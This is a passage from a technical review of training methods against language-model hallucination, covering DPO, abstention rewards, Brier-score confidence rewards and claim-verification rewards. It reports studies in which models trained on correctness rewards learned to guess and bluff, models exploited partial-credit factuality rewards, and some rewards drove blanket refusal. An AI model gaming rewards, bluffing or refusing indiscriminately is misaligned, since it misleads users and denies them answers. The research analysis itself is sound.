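Repaired pairs help only if the model can learn the preferred answers. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO cannot teach an answer that the reference model would almost never give. They study models that describe images, where a hallucination is a statement that conflicts with the picture. If the tuned model gives some answer with positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the divergence between the two models grows without limit, and no finite reward can offset it.

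However, "never" is too strong, because a language model gives every answer a nonzero probability and the penalty grows slowly as the reference probability falls. If a true answer has a reference probability of one in a billion, a reward gap of about $25\beta$ makes it 99 times as likely as the false answers. The objective permits a gap of that size, which is roughly three times the gap in the abstention example.

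The more serious obstacle is that DPO's training steps shrink as the preferred answer gains on its reference probability, even if a long answer remains extremely unlikely. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 1% under the reference model, and training raises each to 10%. The answer's probability rises from $10^{-200}$ to $10^{-100}$, and $\rho(y_w)$ is now 230. At $\beta=0.1$, if the rejected answer's probability has not changed, the next step is about five billion times smaller than the first. Training on this pair has effectively stopped, although the model still has practically no chance of producing the correct answer.

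This problem also affects RLHF, although Yang and colleagues present it as specific to DPO because ordinary RLHF samples its answers from the model during training. Sampling this way avoids wasted pairs, but RLHF has the same objective as DPO, and a model that never samples the correct answer is never rewarded for it.

This explains a pattern in earlier work on image descriptions. Some developers paired correct descriptions with copies containing inserted errors, but the model might never have made those errors itself. Others had experts correct the model's own descriptions, which could make the preferred answer too unfamiliar to the model. Pairs in which the model wrote both answers worked best, although both may contain the same hallucination. Yang and colleagues therefore have GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, correct the model's descriptions with as few changes as possible. They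 first run instruction tuning on the corrected descriptions to make them likely, then apply a form of DPO with the newly tuned model as the reference. Using 4,800 examples, they report that LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rates on two tests were 13.26% and 5.39% lower than with the best earlier method, which used 16,000.

For facts recalled from memory, that intermediate step brings back the original problem. The model can check a corrected image description against the picture, but a corrected birthday is an Unknown fact, and instruction tuning on it has the effects that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Training the model to prefer "I don't know" is safer, provided that earlier tuning has made it abstain often enough for preference tuning to reinforce the behavior.

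### Fewer falsehoods and worse calibration

Preference data without factuality labels has had mixed effects on hallucination. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks with a supplied text, though that comparison includes the effect of instruction tuning. In the F-DPO experiments, ordinary DPO lowered the hallucination rate of two models and raised that of five. Those five results may exaggerate the harm, because the researchers balanced the data by factuality labels before swapping any pairs, which could have given ordinary DPO more false preferred answers than usual.

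Preference tuning can also worsen confidence calibration, as OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 showed after reinforcement learning. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows that this can happen even with honest raters. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each is right exactly that often. A reward model that scores each answer by its chance of being right gives the first an advantage of 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$, tuning multiplies the first answer's odds by $e^2$ and raises its probability to about 92%, though it is still right only 60% of the time.

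The same step reduces errors. Tuning raises the share of sampled answers that are right from 52% to about 58%, because the model chooses the better answer more often. This helps someone who reads a single answer without checking it, but the tuning seriously harms a system that uses the model's probabilities to decide when to abstain, since the model now gives a 92% probability to an answer that is right only 60% of the time. R-Tuning's separate statement of certainty could restore some of this information, but its labels record which questions the base model answered correctly, so a developer who changes the model's answers with preference tuning would need to retest the model and relabel the questions.

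## The view that models should be rewarded for admitting what they do not know

Preference tuning teaches a model to abstain only if the preference data favour abstention, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers care about most favour guessing. Nearly all of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so tuning models to score well on them teaches the models to guess. Kalai and colleagues ask test makers to subtract points for errors, and other researchers have built the same idea into training rewards.

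### Why guessing pays

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses the birthdays of 1,000 strangers will get about three right and make about 997 false statements, and it will outrank a model that abstains on all 1,000. Access to a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

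In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published a review of how ten popular benchmarks grade answers. Nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining, including the exam-style tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro and the software-repair test SWE-bench. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that includes made-up information. Several of the other nine also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

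It is reasonable to assume that developers train their models to do well on these tests. Reinforcement learning with a verifier doesn't require this assumption, because the grade is the reward.

### What a correctness reward does to refusal

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models declined to answer before and after reinforcement finetuning. They tuned four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know, but the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as word problems with a missing quantity. All four models refused less often on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable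 word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

As a remedy, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by deleting a condition or making it vague. On these problems, the model earned the reward only by refusing to answer.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
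|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Accuracy, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| Accuracy, 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The smallest model hardly learned to refuse at this share and needed 30%.

This is good evidence that a correctness reward erodes refusal, but much weaker evidence for the remedy. Shi and colleagues tested only unanswerable factual questions, such as one about where all aliens live, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%. Their reward also gives zero to both errors and refusals on solvable problems, so a model that has learned to spot defective questions still gains by guessing on hard ones. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's problems by hand and found that about 13% fell short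 of the standard, so the training sometimes rewarded refusals that it shouldn't have.

### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence target $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer is right with probability $p$ should then answer only if

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0.$$

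Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)-(1-p)t>0$, which simplifies to $p>t$. Answering therefore pays exactly when the model's confidence is above the target.

At $t=0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is $0.6-0.4\times 3=-0.6$, compared with $+0.6$ under ordinary grading.

| Target $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
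|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.50 |

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, for instance in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have done the same, usually without telling the model about the penalty.

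Kalai and colleagues concede that matching penalties to real harms is impractical, since the harm of a wrong answer depends on the question, the application and the users. A wrong drug dose, for example, does more harm than a wrong film title. They argue that an arbitrary confidence target $t$ is acceptable as long as the prompt states it. No single model is best when the penalty is hidden, because a model tuned for a mild penalty will do badly under a harsh one. Stating the penalty allows one model to be best at every target by answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise, which they call behavioural calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

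Stating a confidence target in the prompt settles how sure a model should be before it answers a test question. In a product, someone still has to choose that target, for example for when a patient asks about a dose. A developer who leaves it out of the prompt has in effect chosen whatever target the model learned in training.

### Fixed penalties for errors

The simplest training objective picks one target and keeps it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use the reward

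$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if the model abstains,}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

which is the rule above with $t=0.5$. They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

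Suppose a group contains one false answer and one abstention. Right-or-wrong grading gives both −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-valued reward gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the false answer an advantage of −1. If the group instead contains an abstention and a correct answer, the abstention scores below average and training discourages it. The model can therefore learn to abstain on the questions it tends to get wrong, without anyone labelling those questions beforehand.

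Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages over all four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory, before training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| From memory, right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| From memory, three-valued reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |
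| With retrieved documents, before training | 54.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| With retrieved documents, right-or-wrong reward | 47.7% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
| With retrieved documents, three-valued reward | 18.8% | 44.4% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward also eliminated abstention on factual questions, and it increased errors when the model answered from memory. The three-valued reward cut errors by more than half, both when the model answered from memory and when it had documents. The model's accuracy fell by about one point from memory and rose with documents, though by less than under the right-or-wrong reward.

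The same experiments cast some doubt on relabelling, the approach behind R-Tuning in the previous section. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and marked a question as unknown if all of them were wrong. A model instruction-tuned to answer "I don't know" to those questions abstained on 91% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 2.7% for a model trained with the three-valued reward. Adding the labels to the three-valued reward, so that abstaining on an unknown question earned +1, lowered the score on CRAG (right answers minus wrong ones) from 37.2 to 32.7. Wei and colleagues attribute the drop to outdated labels, because what a model can answer changes during training.

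They also tried abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 and concluded that zero is best. But they judged the results by a score that gives zero for an abstention, so the choice of score partly determined the conclusion. If the score gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would lead by about 51.6 to 49.2.

### Adjusting the reward for abstention

With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $r$ for an abstention, a model that would be right with probability $p$ gets a higher expected reward from answering when $2p-1>r$, or $p>(1+r)/2$. Changing $r$ therefore has the same effect as changing $t$. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied $r$ while training two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, to which they added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

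| Abstention reward | Confidence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

In the first row, neither model abstained, as the formula predicts. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at $r=-0.5$ abstaining never beats guessing.

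Granite's collapse also makes sense, because it answered only 46.8% of the questions correctly before training. At $r=0$, answering everything at that accuracy earns slightly less than abstaining on everything, so a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones should stop answering. Granite could tell them apart to some extent, since it still answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 right, but at $r=0.3$ it abstained on everything. Qwen-3-4B began at 67.5%, just above the 65% at which answering everything earns as much as abstaining when $r=0.3$, and it kept answering more than half the questions. The best abstention reward thus depends on the model and the difficulty of the questions, and a value that suits one model can make another abstain on everything. The next section covers a proof that minimising falsehoods alone leads to universal refusal.

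Qwen's errors fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost nearly one correct answer for each error it avoided. These figures come from a test set of only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite did not learn to abstain from the reward alone. The untuned model abstained on 0.03% of problems, and training cannot reinforce a response that the model almost never samples. Jha and colleagues therefore first ran instruction tuning with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the questions. After reinforcement learning, this model was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the untuned model's errors while lowering accuracy by about ten points. The result compares poorly with reinforcement learning alone, which was right on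 66% of problems and wrong on 34%, because adding the instruction tuning lowered errors by only eight points and accuracy by 31.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training with a fixed target gives the model a single attitude to risk. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to avoid this by drawing a random target $t$ for each mathematics problem, stating it in the prompt and using the penalty $t/(1-t)$. This failed in preliminary runs. The model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often even at $t=0$, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

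They suspect that random targets make the training signal too noisy. The size of the penalty may also have contributed. At $t=0.99$, the penalty for an error is 99 points. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so in a group that contains an error, a correct answer and an abstention receive almost the same credit.

Their second method asks the model to state a confidence $q$ with every answer and leaves the threshold for later. The system shows the answer if $q\ge t$ and abstains otherwise, so a user can change $t$ without retraining. For the reward, they rescale the scores to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for an abstention, which keeps the break-even point at $p=t$, and average over all targets from 0 to 1. Let $v$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

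$$R=\int_0^q(2v-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt=2qv-q^2=v-(q-v)^2.$$

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already constructed the same reward differently, by subtracting the Brier score $(q-v)^2$ from the usual correctness reward $v$. The Brier score is a measure of forecasting error (Brier, 1950).

To see why honesty is the best policy, suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is

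$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only if the stated confidence equals the true probability, which makes the scoring rule strictly proper. A model whose answer is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average if it says so and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Claiming certainty earns less because the reward is averaged over targets, and the model then answers at every target between 0.6 and 1, where it would have done better to abstain. With honest confidence, the average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

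The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it zero confidence. Some proper scoring rules would not work in place of the Brier score. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with 50% confidence earns $0.5-\ln 2\approx-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model would earn more from nonsense than from an honest attempt until its confidence reached about 65%. Damani and colleagues show that bounded scoring rules avoid this problem if the correctness term has enough weight. Wu and colleagues also tested a logarithmic reward, but kept it bounded by clipping the confidence away from 0 and 1.

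### How well the confidence holds up

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten groups by confidence.

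| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

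On the six other tests, calibration error was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training, but the researchers acknowledge that this is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. On unfamiliar subjects, the model's stated confidence is therefore more reliable than before, but still a poor basis for a strict threshold.

Wu and colleagues make bolder claims about transfer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, which has 100 very hard problems. The model trained with a Brier reward solved 39.5% of them, compared with 36.1% for the one trained with a correctness reward. Given one right and one wrong answer, the Brier-trained model gave the right one higher confidence about 90% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary training and 71% for GPT-5, whose confidence the researchers obtained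 by asking for it.

The small model easily beats GPT-5 on their headline measure, which works out to the logarithm of the ratio between a model's average confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. That ratio was about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems, and averaged over all targets, it would still give about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with only about 1.5 for the small model. The result shows that a small model can learn to rank its own answers well, but not that it is safer to ask than GPT-5.

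The Brier-trained model also took a harder test, without further training, on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the first section. Its calibration error was 0.459, down from 0.821 before training. The paper's abstract describes this as on par with Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4. It is close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.451, but Grok-4 had 0.307 and GPT-5 had 0.098. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of this size means that its stated confidence was typically around 50%. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it would still give false answers to at least 40% of the questions, compared with about 80% before training. Some of the benefit of training on mathematics therefore carried over to factual questions, but far less than a user would need.

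Wu and colleagues also tried taking confidence from the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning algorithms train to predict the reward. This confidence transferred even less. Its calibration error was the lowest of all on BeyondAIME, at 0.061, but 0.665 on SimpleQA. A later section covers whether models contain the uncertainty that such rewards rely on.

In longer answers, the user reads every step, but the verifier checks only the final result. Wu and colleagues had the model state its confidence in each step, then applied the Brier reward to the combined confidence. Multiplying the confidences lets the model overrate every step, since ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead means the model must give at least one step low confidence to express doubt about the answer. On BeyondAIME, this reduced the calibration error for single steps from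 0.456 before training to 0.258, compared with 0.311 for multiplication.

### Learning from partners

All these rewards require someone to decide how bad an error is, or at least to average over a range of possible severities. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) proposes that models learn what they know from collaborative self-play, in which a model trains by working with copies of itself.

Cooperation could give models a reason to admit ignorance. Suppose two copies of a model see different documents, and both earn a point if their joint answer is right. If the copy without the relevant document bluffs, its partner may abandon a correct answer, and both lose the point. Admitting ignorance is then the better choice, even though the reward counts only right answers and contains no $t$. But if neither copy knows the answer, they lose nothing by guessing, just as under right-or-wrong grading.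 This team reward would teach a model to be honest with its partners, but making the team honest with its users would still require a penalty for errors.

### Whether new grading would change training

Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, to penalise wrong answers, and they expect little from additional hallucination tests. They argue that one test can stop models from beginning too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower scores elsewhere, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every other test. Ranking by accuracy can favour a model that makes twice as many errors. On CRAG with retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 60.3% accuracy and 39.5% errors when trained with the right-or-wrong reward, and 56.6% accuracy and 19.4% errors when trained with the three-valued reward.

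Developers choose their own training rewards, so they can reward abstention before benchmarks do. When right-or-wrong grading was still the norm, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which traded a little accuracy on SimpleQA for abstaining far more often.

If models state their confidence, the conflict with accuracy rankings may also be less severe than Kalai and colleagues suggest. A model trained with the Brier reward always gives its best answer, and its accuracy was within a point of ordinary training in one study and above it in the other. A leaderboard could rank such a model by accuracy, while a hospital could hide every answer below 90% confidence. But an accuracy ranking gives developers no reason to make the stated confidence match how often the model is right. To give them one, test makers would have to collect the confidence along with the answer and score both.

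## The view that training should check each claim against evidence

Rewarding right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently requires a verifier that can tell them apart. Verification is easy when a question has one short answer, but a biography may contain thirty claims, some true and some false, with no reference text to compare them with. Several research groups therefore check the claims in long answers against retrieved documents and reward the model based on the results. Their verifier serves the same purpose as the invalidity oracle in the theory of negative examples, but unlike the oracle, it makes mistakes.

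One argument for this approach is that rewards for mathematics and code seem to do little for factual accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured the share of claims in long answers that a web search could support. Across six tests, the share was 45% for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, and 55% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. QwQ-32B, another early reasoning model, scored 38%, compared with 51% for Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code caused the lower scores, though a comparison of finished models can't isolate the cause.

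### Five claims and two rewards

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Marta Lund, an invented botanist. The model samples several answers. In one, Lund was born in Bergen, studied in Oslo, published a guide to Arctic mosses in 1931, taught in Uppsala and died in 1958. A second language model splits this answer into five separately checkable claims. A search engine or a stored collection of documents supplies passages about each claim, and a language model compares the claim with those passages. The passages support the first three claims, don't mention Uppsala, and give 1962 as the year of death.

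A formula turns these verdicts into a reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually the GRPO of the previous section, then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues get their verdicts from VeriScore, a published claim-checking program that uses Google Search, and compute

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu J.$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. $J$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. For Lund, $F=3$ and $T=5$, so the precision term is 0.5. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\mu=0.1$, detail adds about 0.014 and a favourable judgment adds 0.1, for a total of about 0.614.

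*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. To save time, the verifier checks the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims. The Lund biography gets 0 because its year of death contradicts the documents. The Uppsala claim doesn't affect the reward, since no document contradicts it.

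| What the model writes about Lund | Supported claims | Precision term | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five claims | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| No year of death | 3 of 4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| No year of death, no Uppsala | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Only the birthplace | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 of 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards give different incentives for adding detail. If a model adds a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported, the expected precision term changes from $F/(T+1)$ to $(F+p)/(T+2)$, which is an increase exactly when $p>F/(T+1)$. A model with three supported claims out of three should therefore add a fourth only if it is more than 75% sure that the claim is supported. Under the binary reward, another claim can never improve the chance of passing, so any incentive to add detail must come from elsewhere.

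### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added the other two terms because a model can score high precision with unhelpful answers. In an early run, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" with the statement that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions that another model had written. For 3,000 of these, they sampled ten answers each and used the most accurate one for instruction tuning. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six tests. In the last column, GPT-4o compares each answer with the untuned model's.

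| Terms in the reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
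| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The relevance term clearly matters. Without it, the model stated more facts, but GPT-4o rated the answers lower because many of the facts had little to do with the question. The detail term matters less than the paper's summary suggests, and the researchers set its weight to zero in their main model. The 1 in the denominator of the precision term probably provides some of the reward for detail, since ten supported claims out of ten score 0.91 and one out of one scores only 0.5.

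Tuning on preference pairs with DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the results to the untuned model's answers only 37.8% of the time. This is good evidence for scoring the model's current answers during training, although the DPO pairs ranked answers only by precision, not relevance. The tuned model is still far from reliable on a test that asks for biographies, where the share of supported claims rose from 26% to 47%.

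### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a model can game a reward that gives partial credit. It can raise a precision score by adding trivial or irrelevant true claims, whereas under a binary reward an answer with an error gets no credit, however many true claims are added. They also tested three alternatives: a VeriScore cut off at 0.5, the share of claims that no document contradicts, and a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier. Models learned to exploit each one, and the quality of their answers fell.

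The researchers took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and stored up to ten web pages for each prompt before training. They tuned two Qwen3 reasoning models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two tests. When the answers were biographies, total claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model dropped were mostly errors.

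After training with the binary reward, wrong answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, fell from 71% to 27% when the prompt allowed "I don't know". The model abstained on 55% of the questions, and its right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced the model's recall of facts. Its average score on ten tests of other abilities rose from 61.6 to 62.2. In the same experiments, a VeriScore reward left 40.6% of long-form claims unsupported and lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 for the binary reward.

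The models kept their abilities partly because the researchers stopped training when a model's score dropped by more than 10% on any of the ability tests. They therefore chose the models partly by their scores on the same tests later used to evaluate them.

The binary reward also raises a worry that applies to any objective that only counts falsehoods. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, prove that such an objective ends in refusal. Suppose question $q$ arises with probability $w_q$, the model attempts it with probability $a_q$, and an attempt is false with probability $e_q$. The rate of falsehoods is then

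$$\sum_q w_q\,a_q\,e_q.$$

No term can be negative, so if the model is imperfect and every attempt carries some risk, the sum is zero only when every $a_q$ is zero, meaning the model refuses every question. Gui and colleagues also prove that a reward for correct answers alone removes refusal, because guessing then always has a higher expected reward than refusing.

The binary reward avoids this outcome through the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A reward of 0 or 1 multiplies the odds of passing answers by $e^{1/\beta}$, according to the formula for the ideal tuned model in the section on preference data. At the penalty weights $\beta$ used here, between 0.001 and 0.003, this factor is so large that the ideal model would be the reference model with every contradicted answer removed and the relative probabilities of the remaining answers unchanged.

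This filter favours short answers mainly where the model is often wrong. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers contain thirty claims and 10% contain five. If the documents contradict each claim with probability 5%, independently, a long answer passes 21% of the time and a short one 77%, and the filtered model still writes long answers about 71% of the time. If the probability is 30%, long answers almost never pass, and 99.9% of the answers that pass are short.

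Actual training doesn't follow this ideal exactly. In one set of runs, a penalty weight of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The ideal models for the two weights are practically the same, so the difference must come from the training process. A developer therefore can't rely on the formula to choose the weight and has to check the model's answers.

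### A checklist instead of a search

Live searches are slow, and a reward for precision does little to train a model to include everything it has learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems by checking claims before training. They sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims and compare them with a stored copy of Wikipedia. They remove duplicates and minor details from the supported claims and use the rest as a checklist for that question. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small truth model, which gives any claim a score $s(c)$ between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

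During training, a language model compares each new answer with the checklist. If the answer agrees with $N_c$ items, contradicts $N_x$ and omits $N_m$, the main rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x+N_m},\qquad R_{\text{precision}}=\frac{N_c}{N_c+N_x},\qquad R_{\text{truth}}=\text{average of } s(c)\text{ over all claims}.$$

The best version weights them by 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and adds smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

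Suppose Lund's checklist contains her birthplace, her studies, her book and the correct year of death. The five-claim biography agrees with three items and contradicts one, so its recall and precision are both 0.75. If its truth scores average 0.7, the weighted sum is 0.725. An answer that states only her birthplace, with a truth score of 0.9, still does slightly better, at 0.76. But an answer that states all four facts correctly, with an average truth score of 0.9, gets 0.95.

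Li, Wang and colleagues tuned the base model Qwen2.5-14B with several weightings. The next table also includes a model they tuned with live scores from FActScore, an older claim checker. The FActScore column gives the share of supported claims on the FActScore benchmark. LongWiki is a test of long answers based on Wikipedia, and its recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32.

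| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 |
| Live FActScore | 54.8% | 0.532 | 0.473 |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| Truth model only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 |
| Checklist and truth model | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 |

The truth model alone made the answers accurate but sparse, and the checklist alone hardly improved accuracy. Together they improved both accuracy and detail, although the truth model alone was more precise. The combined reward raised FActScore from 36.6% to 55.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 40.0% to 59.3% for the 32-billion one. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned 14-billion model, from 61.1% to 65.0%, so ordinary tuning might have achieved part of the improvement over the base models.

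The researchers argue for this design on the grounds that a model should express what it already knows and learn no new facts in this phase. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained on the language model's own claims does better than one trained on a stronger model's text. The argument is harder to reconcile with Li, Wang and colleagues' claim that the checklists can be reused for models of other sizes. A 7-billion-parameter model that must cover facts from a 32-billion-parameter model's checklist would face the same Unknown facts that do harm in instruction tuning. A checklist also can't credit true statements that none of the eight sampled answers contained, so those are left to the truth model.

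### Rewards for single steps

All these designs give the whole answer a single score, which rewards every reasoning step when the last one is a lucky guess and penalizes every step when the last one is a mistake. *FaithRL* checks each step separately, on questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. Each training question comes with a list of the facts needed to answer it. A verifier, Llama-3.3-70B, judges whether each step relies only on those facts, so a true but irrelevant statement fails.

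The reward for the final answer is $+y_0$ if it is correct, 0 if the model refuses an answerable question, and $-x_0$ if it is false, where $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the untuned model's rates of correct and false answers. Refusing an unanswerable question counts as correct. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage for each answer, and *FaithRL* multiplies the advantage at each step by a weight:

$$M=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for a supported step in an above-average answer,}\\ 1 & \text{for an unsupported step in any other answer,}\\ \alpha & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

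The best results came at $\alpha=0$, where training ignores unsupported steps in good answers and supported steps in bad ones.

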